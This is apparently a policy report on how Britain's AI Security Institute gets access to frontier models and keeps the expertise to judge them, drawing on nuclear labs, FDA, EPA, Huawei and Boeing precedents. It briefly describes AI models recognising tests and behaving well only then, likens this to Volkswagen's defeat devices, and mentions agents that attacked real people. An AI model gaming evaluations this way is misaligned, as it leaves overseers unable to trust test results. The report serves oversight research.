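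Officials went through a draft of the framework with the companies on 4 August and planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). That seems backwards for safety, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

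The interruption in Britain began before anyone reported a White House request. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-launch testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) notes that AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week.

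On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and was meant to secure American systems before the models were shared with partners. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless the US government had already finished testing that model.

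The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the change gave American developers more freedom to cooperate with Britain. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) adds that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change and that it covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

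Cavanaugh and Camilleri count an interruption of 17 days, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption itself was probably longer. It had begun by 1 September for Anthropic's most capable model, 40 days before the Telegraph's story. After access resumed, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November but had the model for only four days before release.

### What the law can compel

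| Government | Can it demand a model for testing? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, mainly once the model is on the EU market | Yes, within the EU |
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| United States | Not under the June order | In practice yes, through export controls |

The European Commission has the clearest powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a model through an API, or to the source code, if the provider's documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little record of how well they work.

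These powers would probably not have got the Commission a copy of Mythos 5.1. The Act applies to models on the EU market and mostly excludes research and testing before release, so a company that offers a model only to American organisations may have no obligations to the Commission for that model. This is an important weakness because the models developers hold back are often the most dangerous. AISI's voluntary access has weaker legal backing but, when it works, comes earlier.

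Britain has promised an AI law for some time. In its reply to the 2024 committee report, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* notes that ministers also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. But they wanted to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so the law might still have left AISI without the power to demand access to models.

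By autumn 2026 the promise had become vaguer. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not promise a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

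Burnham's announcement of 30 November didn't mention a frontier AI bill either. One of its principles was independent checks on developers, and Burnham told MPs that the experts doing them might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which ministers had reportedly added the power to inspect AI companies. If Parliament passes that clause as reported, Britain could gain a power over foreign developers through a cyber security law before it has a law on frontier AI.

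A separate bill from Labour MP Alex Sobel would go much further. Jones reports that it would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor its possible precursors. Since the leading developers do most of their training abroad, a British ban would have little effect on the models AISI needs to test.

Members of the US Congress have proposed three laws on frontier AI: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. An American law would matter more to AISI than a British one because it would bind most of the leading developers in their home country. But it could hurt AISI's access as well as help it. A duty to give models to an American regulator wouldn't oblige developers to give them to AISI, and a law that required US review first could make September's delay permanent. The most important clause for the British would be one that lets American officials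 share models or results with allied institutes.

### Whether dependence makes an institute timid

If AISI's need for developers' next models made it timid, we should see it avoid public criticism, particularly when its access was in danger.

AISI's record in 2026 mostly suggests that it was willing to publish findings that reflected badly on developers. On 4 August it published its incident report, which embarrassed both Anthropic and AISI. It published critical findings on GPT-6 Astra in late September, while access was interrupted, and an unfavourable study of Mythos 5 on 23 October, less than two weeks after access returned. Ministers also appeared willing to criticise developers. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to warn in a speech on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story, that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

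The evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish AISI is weak, although it withheld the model four weeks after the incident report. Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, and the later White House request applied to OpenAI as well. Anthropic also published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's and agreed with much of AISI's account, which a company trying to punish its critic would be unlikely to do. But AISI couldn't have known in September how the dispute would end, and it might be more careful next time.

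These cases also aren't a fair sample. AISI could hardly have kept quiet about agents that had attacked real people, and by October it was public knowledge which model was mainly responsible. AISI would be more likely to be timid about findings that only it and the developer know about.

According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, MPs asked AISI in 2024 to disclose which models it had tested before release, a summary of the results, and whether it had requested changes to make the models safer. If AISI published this information every year, outsiders could fairly easily check whether it requested fewer changes from a company that had recently threatened to withhold a model. Publishing the number of requests, and how many the developer accepted, would reveal few technical secrets.

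CAISI's experience suggests that an institute's own government may threaten its work more than AI developers do. Chris Fall's predecessor as director reportedly held the job for only four days, and the centre has since stopped publishing its research. No developer is known to have asked it to stop. A legal right to access models would protect CAISI from uncooperative companies, but it wouldn't make the White House let CAISI publish. The law would also have to protect the director's job and the centre's right to publish.

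### Whether compulsion would cost cooperation

The opposite worry is that legal powers would make helpful developers reluctant. Events in the US in 2026 are a rough test of this, because the government put heavy pressure on developers without formally changing the law on testing.

The companies kept cooperating with the government. After the export controls, Anthropic worked with officials to get its models back on the market. OpenAI let the government preview GPT-5.6 and accepted the limited release. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government a cyber model before release. In September, two governments wanted different things from Anthropic. It gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations with the approval of the US government, which could take its products off the market, and left out AISI, which had no power over it.

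This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal powers, because the US government is a large customer as well as a regulator, and both companies have their headquarters and most of their operations in the United States. Britain could pass the same powers and get less access. The comparison also measures whether companies handed over models, which gives little evidence of whether they were frank.

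A loss of frankness would matter most where AISI has had the deepest access, such as when OpenAI let it switch off safeguards one at a time. A law requiring this kind of help would be hard to write in advance, because nobody knows which experiments will be worth doing. A legal minimum might therefore work better than a detailed list of duties. For example, a law could require developers to give AISI a working model, a helpful-only version and 20 working days, and leave deeper research to voluntary agreement. Developers would then gain less by withdrawing from the agreement, since AISI would still get the minimum.

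Some developers now say they want governments to act. Burnham told MPs that people at the companies had said "intervention is needed". A company risks little by telling a prime minister this in private, and it may expect rules that suit it. Still, several of the companies' leaders have publicly asked for rules, which makes it hard to argue that any legal power would wreck cooperation.

The American events show that a government can use its power over models for purposes other than testing. The administration decided which customers could use the models, kept its framework secret and delayed an ally's tests. AISI ended up with less access even though the companies cooperated throughout.

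### What would have protected AISI in September

A British frontier model would have been a poor substitute for the models AISI lost access to in September, as it would have been for Fable 5 in June. Tests on it wouldn't have shown whether Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or the two new GPT-6 models were dangerous.

Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models launched on 22 September, so AISI could presumably still test them, but only after release and as an ordinary customer, with the models' safeguards in place. Losing access to Mythos 5.1 was more serious, because British organisations couldn't get it at all.

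A national model might also have given Britain something to trade. The US government would have wanted to know what a capable British model could do, and the two countries could have agreed to test each other's. This is probably the best argument for building one in light of September, but building a model for this purpose would be expensive. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the November Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Even if all of it went on a single training run, it would cover well under half of the rough $2.3 billion estimate. Britain already has other things to trade, including AISI's cyber ranges and what its intelligence agencies know about attackers.

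AISI's research that needs no developer's consent was never at risk. For research that does need consent, British legislation would have helped with developers who were simply unwilling to give access, but not with Mythos 5.1 if the US government had insisted on blocking access. The US government had shown in June that it could legally bar foreigners from using a model, and a British court couldn't have overruled that. A British law would then have forced Anthropic to break either British or US rules, and it would almost certainly have followed the US ones.

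Diplomacy restored the access, and an agreement between the two governments would make it depend less on one minister's lobbying. The agreement could let AISI's testers join the American review. CAISI's agreements already provide for evaluators from across the US government and for testing in classified facilities, so the practical step would be to admit British staff with security clearance. Both countries could then test a model during the same 30 days, and US officials would no longer have to choose between reviewing it first and sharing it with an ally.

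## How national laboratories keep the skill to judge a technology

Even secure access to developers' models and records is of little use to an institute whose staff can't interpret them. The US government has had the same problem with rockets and nuclear weapons, because it pays other organisations to do most of the work but still has to judge the results. Its weapons laboratories are the best precedent for the claim that people have to build a technology to stay good at judging it.

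### Contractors and the officials who judge them

By 1962 the US government was spending over $10 billion a year on research and development, up from about $100 million in the late 1930s. More than 80 per cent of the work took place outside government. President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the arrangement. The result was the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), known as the Bell Report.

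Bell and the five officials who signed the report with him wanted the government to keep relying heavily on contractors. But they thought government officials had to choose the work, supervise it and evaluate the results, and needed technical competence to do so. Without that competence, outside advice could turn into "de facto technical decisionmaking".

The signatories also warned that the government could gradually lose the ability to manage its own programmes, even though each decision to contract something out might be sensible. They thought its laboratories were already getting weaker, partly because contractors were competing for the same people. Some officials in charge of large programmes earned much less than contractors' staff who handled small parts of them. The signatories wanted higher pay, more authority for laboratory directors, and "significant and challenging work" for the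 laboratories.

In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) told Congress that he had approved the report. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962) agreed with most of it that September. The evidence came from questionnaires and interviews, so it mainly shows what experienced officials believed. They didn't think the government had to build the main systems itself. They thought the work best suited to the government's own laboratories included research, feasibility studies and evaluation, which is close to what AISI does now.

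### What NASA kept in-house

James Webb, one of the signatories, ran NASA, which had inherited teams used to doing their own engineering. These included Wernher von Braun's rocket group in Alabama and the staff of NACA, the aeronautics body the AI Council took as a model. According to Lambright's *The NASA-Industry-University Nexus*, government staff in this tradition did most of the engineering and even some of the production.

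NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, gave most of the new work to industry, partly to expand quickly and partly to keep government small. By the time he left in January 1961, 85 per cent of the agency's $1 billion budget was going to companies. But Glennan had technical specialists to advise him on large contracts. When five companies bid to develop a rocket engine, one estimated the cost at $138 million and another at $24 million. Glennan thought the first figure was too high, and that the second showed the company had no idea how difficult the job was.

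NASA was less sure of its judgement in electronics, which made up about 40 per cent of the cost of its boosters and half the cost of its spacecraft. As Lambright describes it, NASA's leaders wanted more expertise of their own so that they could better direct the companies and universities doing this work, without having to take it over. They knew that the Air Force had got into trouble by relying on contractors whose work it couldn't evaluate. In 1962 they decided to create an Electronics Research Center in the Boston area, close to the universities and companies with the most expertise.

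By 1966 fewer than a tenth of the 420,000 people working on the space programme were civil servants, so a fairly small government staff can oversee a very large technical effort. But NASA's staff included people who had built rockets, and the agency also hired companies to help it manage Apollo. Its record in the 1960s therefore doesn't show how well a staff with no experience of building rockets would have done.

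### The intelligent customer

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has turned the same idea into a standard. Its *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) sets out how its inspectors should check that a nuclear site's operator is an intelligent customer for the work it buys. The operator must know when it needs work done, specify the work, set suitable standards, supervise the contractor, and evaluate the result before accepting it.

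When a contractor prepares a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a plant is safe), the operator's staff must be able to tell whether the contractor used a suitable method and the right data and assumptions. They must also understand the limits of the analysis and be able to challenge it, but they don't necessarily need to know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves. By this standard, AISI's staff could be competent to judge a developer's safety case without being able to train the model.

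The comparison is imperfect because ONR places this duty on the operator, which runs the plant every day and can reject a contractor's work. AISI doesn't run a frontier model for millions of users, and it can't withhold payment from OpenAI when an explanation is poor. Its staff therefore have less practical experience than a nuclear operator's staff, and less power to demand a better explanation.

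The guide is still useful for deciding whom to hire. It tells operators to identify the posts that need particular expertise and to plan for losing the only person who has it. A company building a new reactor may at first rely on the designer's knowledge, but it must plan how to transfer enough of it to its own staff. AISI could do the same for knowledge of large training runs. If only two people there can read a developer's training logs critically, it should have a plan in case both leave.

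### Checking a weapon that nobody can explode

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear part of a weapon, have since had to judge weapons without setting one off. Sandia, a third laboratory, handles the other components. Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, describes how Los Alamos does this each year:

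1. Los Alamos and Sandia staff write a report on each weapon they are responsible for. It summarises inspections, flight tests, experiments, simulations and unresolved faults.
2. A red team with members from all three laboratories reviews the drafts, interviews staff and challenges their conclusions.
3. Four teams from Livermore independently assess the four types of weapon for which Los Alamos is responsible.
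4. The director of Los Alamos writes to the secretaries of energy and defence by the end of September. The letter must say whether an explosive test is needed to resolve any problem, and must summarise what the red team and the Livermore teams found.

By law, the president must send the letter to Congress by the following March. This gives the laboratories a way to report bad news to Congress, and CAISI's staff have no similar channel.

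Besides reading Los Alamos's calculations, Livermore's teams model the weapon themselves, using their own computer codes and different assumptions about the physics, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Both laboratories have more confidence in their results if they are similar. If the results differ, the staff look for the reason and usually learn something about the weapon. The findings go to the director who asked for them and don't affect funding, which makes it easier for the teams to be frank.

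The laboratories could lose this independence. The National Academies reported a concern that they might become too similar as staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share codes. Shared tools create the same problem for government AI institutes. If every institute runs its tests in Inspect, a fault in Inspect could mislead all of them. It would be worth having AISI and CAISI build separate tests for the most important findings and compare results only at the end.

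### Whether judgement survives when people stop designing

The National Academies advise the US government on science. In 2015, 23 years after the last US nuclear test, one of their committees found that peer review at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories was "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, and about half of those involved outsiders.

Some of the most useful reviewers had never worked on a weapon. One, from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, found a mathematical error in a safety component that Sandia's own reviews had missed. Another, who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The committee thought that people very close to a design could overlook its weaknesses.

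The National Academies also found that much of the benefit of a review came before it began, because designers often noticed their own mistakes while redoing calculations to show to other experts. Anthropic similarly found a fourth security incident while gathering material for METR. An outside reviewer can therefore be useful even if the people under review are better engineers, provided they expect competent questions.

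The committee looked for cases where peer review had failed and found no clear examples. That is encouraging, but without explosive tests, a shared mistake about how a weapon would perform could go unnoticed for a long time.

The committee was much more worried about design. The laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992, and in the few recent studies nobody had built the winning design. Congress cancelled the best-known study, for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, before either team had made a prototype. The National Academies expected the last staff with hands-on experience of designing and explosively testing weapons to be gone "in the next decade or so", which is about now. Senior staff at both design laboratories agreed that paper studies alone weren't enough to maintain designers' skills.

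So the laboratories were still good at reviewing weapons more than twenty years after they had stopped designing new ones. But in 2015 they still employed some experienced designers, and they had the records of past tests and expensive machines for new experiments. A study from that year can't show whether the reviews will stay good once the last of those designers has retired. The committee also relied on case studies and discussions with laboratory staff, who would get the new design work, and did not measure skill.

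One of the committee's reasons for keeping design skill applies directly to AI. The committee thought the United States needed people who could design weapons in order to understand foreign weapons programmes, and Congress had asked the laboratories to plan prototypes for that purpose. An inspector can measure a finished weapon, but an analyst with a few clues about a foreign programme has to work out what its engineers could build next, and having designed something similar probably helps a lot. AISI's testing of models is closer to the inspector's work, but it also advises the prime minister on what developers may be able to do in a year, which is closer to the analyst's.

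### What the laboratories contribute to AI safety

The weapons laboratories already do useful AI safety work without training frontier models. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees them, to find out whether Claude could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. The two were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), so the agency was also a possible customer.

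NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. They wrote the list so that the company could use it without seeing more highly classified material. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic couldn't share users' conversations, so it made up test prompts based on examples from the agency. NNSA staff checked the results, and Anthropic used their comments to improve the classifier.

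In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052). FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts, so probably only about 80 were harmless.

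Getting 80 harmless prompts right is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the true rate could still be almost 4 per cent. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which looked at several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results are promising, but they all come from Anthropic, and we can learn little from the 96 per cent figure about how often the classifier would be right in ordinary use.

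Neither side could have done this work alone, because the agency's staff knew which questions would worry a weapons designer and Anthropic knew how to turn that knowledge into a working filter. The building experience that mattered was with weapons rather than AI models.

Los Alamos has a similar role in biology. In July 2024 the laboratory and OpenAI announced a plan to measure how much GPT-4o could help experts and novices carry out standard laboratory tasks. The study needs Los Alamos's biologists and laboratories as well as OpenAI's model. This fits AISI's experience with Zero Energy, where the scarce knowledge was how to defend networks.

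The Genesis Mission may bring the national laboratories closer to building frontier models. When President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, he told the Energy Department to create a platform for training scientific foundation models on federal data. The order doesn't require any laboratory to train a general-purpose frontier model. But staff who train a large model for physics or chemistry would learn how large training runs go wrong, and an AI institute could borrow some of those staff.

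### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

The government owns the weapons it assesses, along with the design records and the results of past tests. Livermore's staff can check their model of a Los Alamos warhead against decades of data. AISI has no comparable records of how OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models. Years of experience building AI models wouldn't make up for the missing records, just as a skilled Livermore designer would struggle to assess a warhead without its test history.

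Weapons also change slowly. The warheads that Los Alamos National Laboratory assesses are decades old, so a designer's knowledge can stay useful for a whole career. AI developers change their training methods within months. An AISI researcher who managed a large run in 2024 would still know how to read a log and where to look for mistakes, but might never have used the methods behind a model released in late 2026. A single training project would not keep an institute's knowledge current for long.

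But testing is far easier in AI. Los Alamos and Livermore rely heavily on expert judgement because they can't explode a weapon to see whether it works. Sandia can test its components, and the National Academies found that its reviews focused more on keeping costs down and reducing the number of expensive tests. AISI can run a model hundreds of times, so it is more like Sandia when it measures what a model can do. It is more like Los Alamos and Livermore when tests can't settle the question, for example when a model may be behaving well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

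### Whether building something smaller would be enough

The National Academies proposed that the laboratories hold design competitions about every five years, each involving a few dozen staff. The teams would design and build a prototype weapon and test it without a nuclear explosion, and the prototype would never enter the stockpile. The National Academies expected the extra cost to be modest, because the staff would be doing work that the laboratories' existing research programmes should include anyway.

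An institute's equivalent would be a mid-sized model that it trained from start to finish, tested and never released. Staff would choose the data, deal with failures during the run, do the post-training and then try to explain the model's behaviour from their own records. Isambard-AI is big enough for this. Five years between projects would be far too long in AI, so the institute would probably need to do this every year.

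Post-training an open-weight model is cheaper, but it exercises fewer skills. Sandia's engineers faced a similar limit when they replaced old parts in existing weapons. The work kept them in practice, but every new part had to fit someone else's design. People who only do post-training likewise never have to choose the original data or rescue a failing run. AISI could do post-training all year and use the annual run to practise the other skills.

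Even a few dozen people would be a large share of AISI's technical staff, so it should first find out how much experience managing large training runs helps. A public builder such as the Swiss team behind Apertus could supply records from a real run and plant several faults in them. AISI would then ask a group of people who had managed large runs and a group of experienced testers who hadn't to find the faults. If both groups did equally well, AISI could spend the money on something else. If the first group did much better, the testers could train a mid-sized model and try again with new records. Their improvement would show how much of the missing skill a smaller project can supply.

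## How regulators test products they do not build

Most product regulators have never built anything like the products they approve, unlike staff at the weapons laboratories, who used to design the weapons they now judge. The regulators' record is therefore a more direct test of whether an AI institute can do useful work without training frontier models. The cases below cover car emissions, telecoms equipment, medicines and airliners.

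### Volkswagen and the official test

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. To get one, a manufacturer must submit its own test results and disclose any part of the design that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. The EPA reviews the application and tests some of the cars at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

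The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes how emissions testing works. The car runs on rollers while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main test lasts 1,874 seconds, and federal regulations set out exactly how the driver must accelerate and brake. This fixed pattern makes results easy to compare between cars, but a dishonest manufacturer can program its software to recognise it.

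Volkswagen's software detected the official test and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The affected diesels went back to the 2009 model year, and the EPA didn't learn of the problem until outsiders published measurements in 2014.

Those measurements came from West Virginia University. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The same two cars emitted about half the limit or less on the official test in a California state laboratory. The third car met the limit on every route except a hilly one, so the instruments probably weren't reading too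 high.

The study was cheap. The university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), put the award at about $69,000 in slides about the project and said that "serendipity played a major role". The non-profit that paid for the study had asked for measurements of European diesels sold in America.

The EPA later told its inspector general that it had missed the fraud because diesels were a very small share of cars, Volkswagen hadn't disclosed the software, and the agency had relied entirely on the standard tests. The auditors didn't examine the EPA's controls from before 2015, so this is largely the agency's own account, although outside experts agreed that there had been no clear warning sign. That judgment seems a little generous, since the EPA had told manufacturers in 1972 that it would refuse to certify cars with "defeat devices", and in 1974 it caught Volkswagen failing to disclose two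 of them. It had also brought cases against General Motors, Ford and Honda in the 1990s.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests. AI models can also develop the ability to detect when they are being tested, called evaluation awareness, without anyone intending it. In both cases, good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of behaviour elsewhere.

The university that measured the exhaust couldn't make Volkswagen explain the results, but the EPA and California's regulator could. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that it had used defeat devices, after the two agencies demanded an explanation. The EPA also refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which stopped their sale in the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

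The EPA has since added "special testing," in which its staff vary the standard tests, use new ones, and measure emissions on the road. In January 2017, after starting this testing, the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in Jeeps and Dodge trucks.

### Huawei and the code that Britain inspected

British evaluators had much deeper access to Huawei's telecoms equipment than the EPA had to Volkswagen's software. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 so that British phone companies could use the Chinese company's products while specialists checked them for security flaws. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its work programme and led the hiring of its senior staff. Everyone who worked there needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Ernst & Young audited the centre's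 independence from Huawei's headquarters each year, and found no major concerns in either of the two years discussed here.

An oversight board chaired by the NCSC's chief executive told the government in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the security risks. The board's *Annual Report 2019* repeated this and said Huawei had made no material progress.

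The evaluators' skill wasn't the problem. With 38 staff, the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. The NCSC called the centre's researchers world-class.

One of the main problems was that nobody could prove that the code they had inspected was the code running in British networks. Engineers write source code, which people can read. Other programs then turn it into a binary, the version that the equipment runs. Reading the source code shows what the equipment does only if the binary came from that source code. To check this, evaluators have to:

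1. Get the complete source code, together with the tools and settings that Huawei used.
2. Build the binary themselves.
3. Compare it with the binary Huawei released, allowing for harmless differences such as dates.
4. Confirm that phone companies have installed that release.

The first step went wrong because Huawei's headquarters had extracted only part of its stored source code to send to Banbury. Headquarters resent everything by the end of 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

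The second step was harder. Huawei built its software on machines that still held files from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same source code. The company and the evaluators chose four products for a trial and, after a great deal of work, could build one of them repeatedly. No British phone company could install that version because it depended on software their networks didn't have. By 2019 the NCSC and the evaluators thought it would be better to redesign Huawei's whole build process than to keep trying to match binaries. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the evaluators had read the right code, not that the code was secure.

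Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, responded that the 2019 report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in the company's equipment (Huawei, 2019). The board had not concluded this. The NCSC made the narrower claim that it believed the defects it knew about were not the result of Chinese state interference. Evaluators who can't confirm that the code they reviewed is the code running on the equipment can't rule out a backdoor in code they never saw.

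The centre was good at finding flaws but couldn't get Huawei to fix their causes. Huawei offered to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the centre's oversight board said it had seen no detailed plan. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress during 2020 on matching source code to binaries, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

By then the government had barred British carriers from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020, as IT World Canada reported. Ministers mainly blamed new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, so the ban is weak evidence that the evaluations changed policy.

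An AI institute has a simpler version of the same problem. A short digital fingerprint can show that two copies of a model's parameters are identical, so nobody would have to rebuild the model. But the institute would need a trustworthy fingerprint from the servers that customers use. That fingerprint also wouldn't cover the product's filters and standing instructions, which the developer can change at any time after the test.

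### Drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes no drugs and seldom runs its own trials. Under American law, a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 it has also had to show through adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. The company must submit data on individual patients, with fuller records for those who died or dropped out because of a side effect. FDA statisticians can redo the analysis, and inspectors can visit hospitals to compare the company's data with patients' original records.

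The FDA can therefore check a company's conclusions without repeating the trial. If the company left out some patients or picked a flattering measure of success, the agency's staff can add those patients back to the analysis or use another measure. The agency still depends on the company having run a suitable trial.

The agency's best-known success came before the 1962 law. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was too weak. Doctors abroad then found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Kelsey had worried mainly about nerve damage and hadn't predicted the birth defects, but her insistence on better evidence kept the drug off the American market.

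The painkiller Vioxx is a less successful example. The FDA approved it in 1999, and a year later a large trial found more heart attacks among people taking it than among those taking an older painkiller. The published article on the trial left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, but the FDA had them in its data. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that the older drug might protect the heart, and since the trial had no placebo group, re-analysis couldn't settle the question. The drug's label didn't include the warning about heart risks until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against placebo confirmed the danger.

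The FDA had the important numbers early but was still slow to act, partly because its legal powers were limited. It could refuse to approve a new drug, but it had much less power to make a company change a label or run another study after approval. Congress strengthened those post-approval powers in 2007.

Trials before approval are also too small to find rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a company that tests its drug on 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. So the FDA also needs reports and medical records from after the launch, much as an AI institute needs deployment data.

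### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an airliner and can ground one it has already certified. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the rest were grounded for 20 months, according to Shepardson (2021), *U.S. audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*.

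Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. The most useful account of how the FAA missed the danger is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review and chose its scope, but excluded staff who had certified the aircraft, and most of the authorities on the team were foreign.

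The FAA lets Boeing employees do part of the certification on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, it initially let them accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. FAA staff at first handled the safety documents on MCAS themselves, then delegated those too. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. Reviewers found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work.

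The reviewers were concerned that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. They didn't object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. It didn't update the safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revised from those for an older 737, and the section on MCAS was removed from a draft pilots' manual.

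The reviewers concluded that FAA specialists couldn't have learned the key details of MCAS from the certification documents, including which signals it relied on and the limits on what it could do. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general also found a "significant misunderstanding" of the system.

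Boeing's safety case depended heavily on pilots reacting correctly if MCAS went wrong. The company assumed that they would restore the aircraft's balance after each activation, so repeated activations would be no worse than one. On both accident flights, the crews didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The reviewers who tried Boeing's engineering simulator noticed that it didn't reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, which pilots may have to use in such an emergency, so pilots tested in it could have found the task easier than it would be in the air.

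The reviewers believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have made the design safer. They wrote this after the crashes, so hindsight may have made the fault look easier to spot. Still, MCAS lacked standard protections such as comparing several sensors, and an experienced engineer who knew how it worked might well have asked why.

Part of the problem was that some FAA engineers had limited knowledge of important technical aspects of the aircraft. The reviewers wanted the agency to have enough experienced specialists and to involve them earlier, but didn't recommend that it design aircraft. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019), who chaired the review and had spent 14 years at the FAA, expected regulators to delegate more because they find it increasingly hard to hire and keep leading technologists.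 Pay makes hiring hard for AI institutes too, so they may also come to rely on developers' staff or private auditors for much of their testing. They would then need enough staff of their own to notice omissions in the paperwork.

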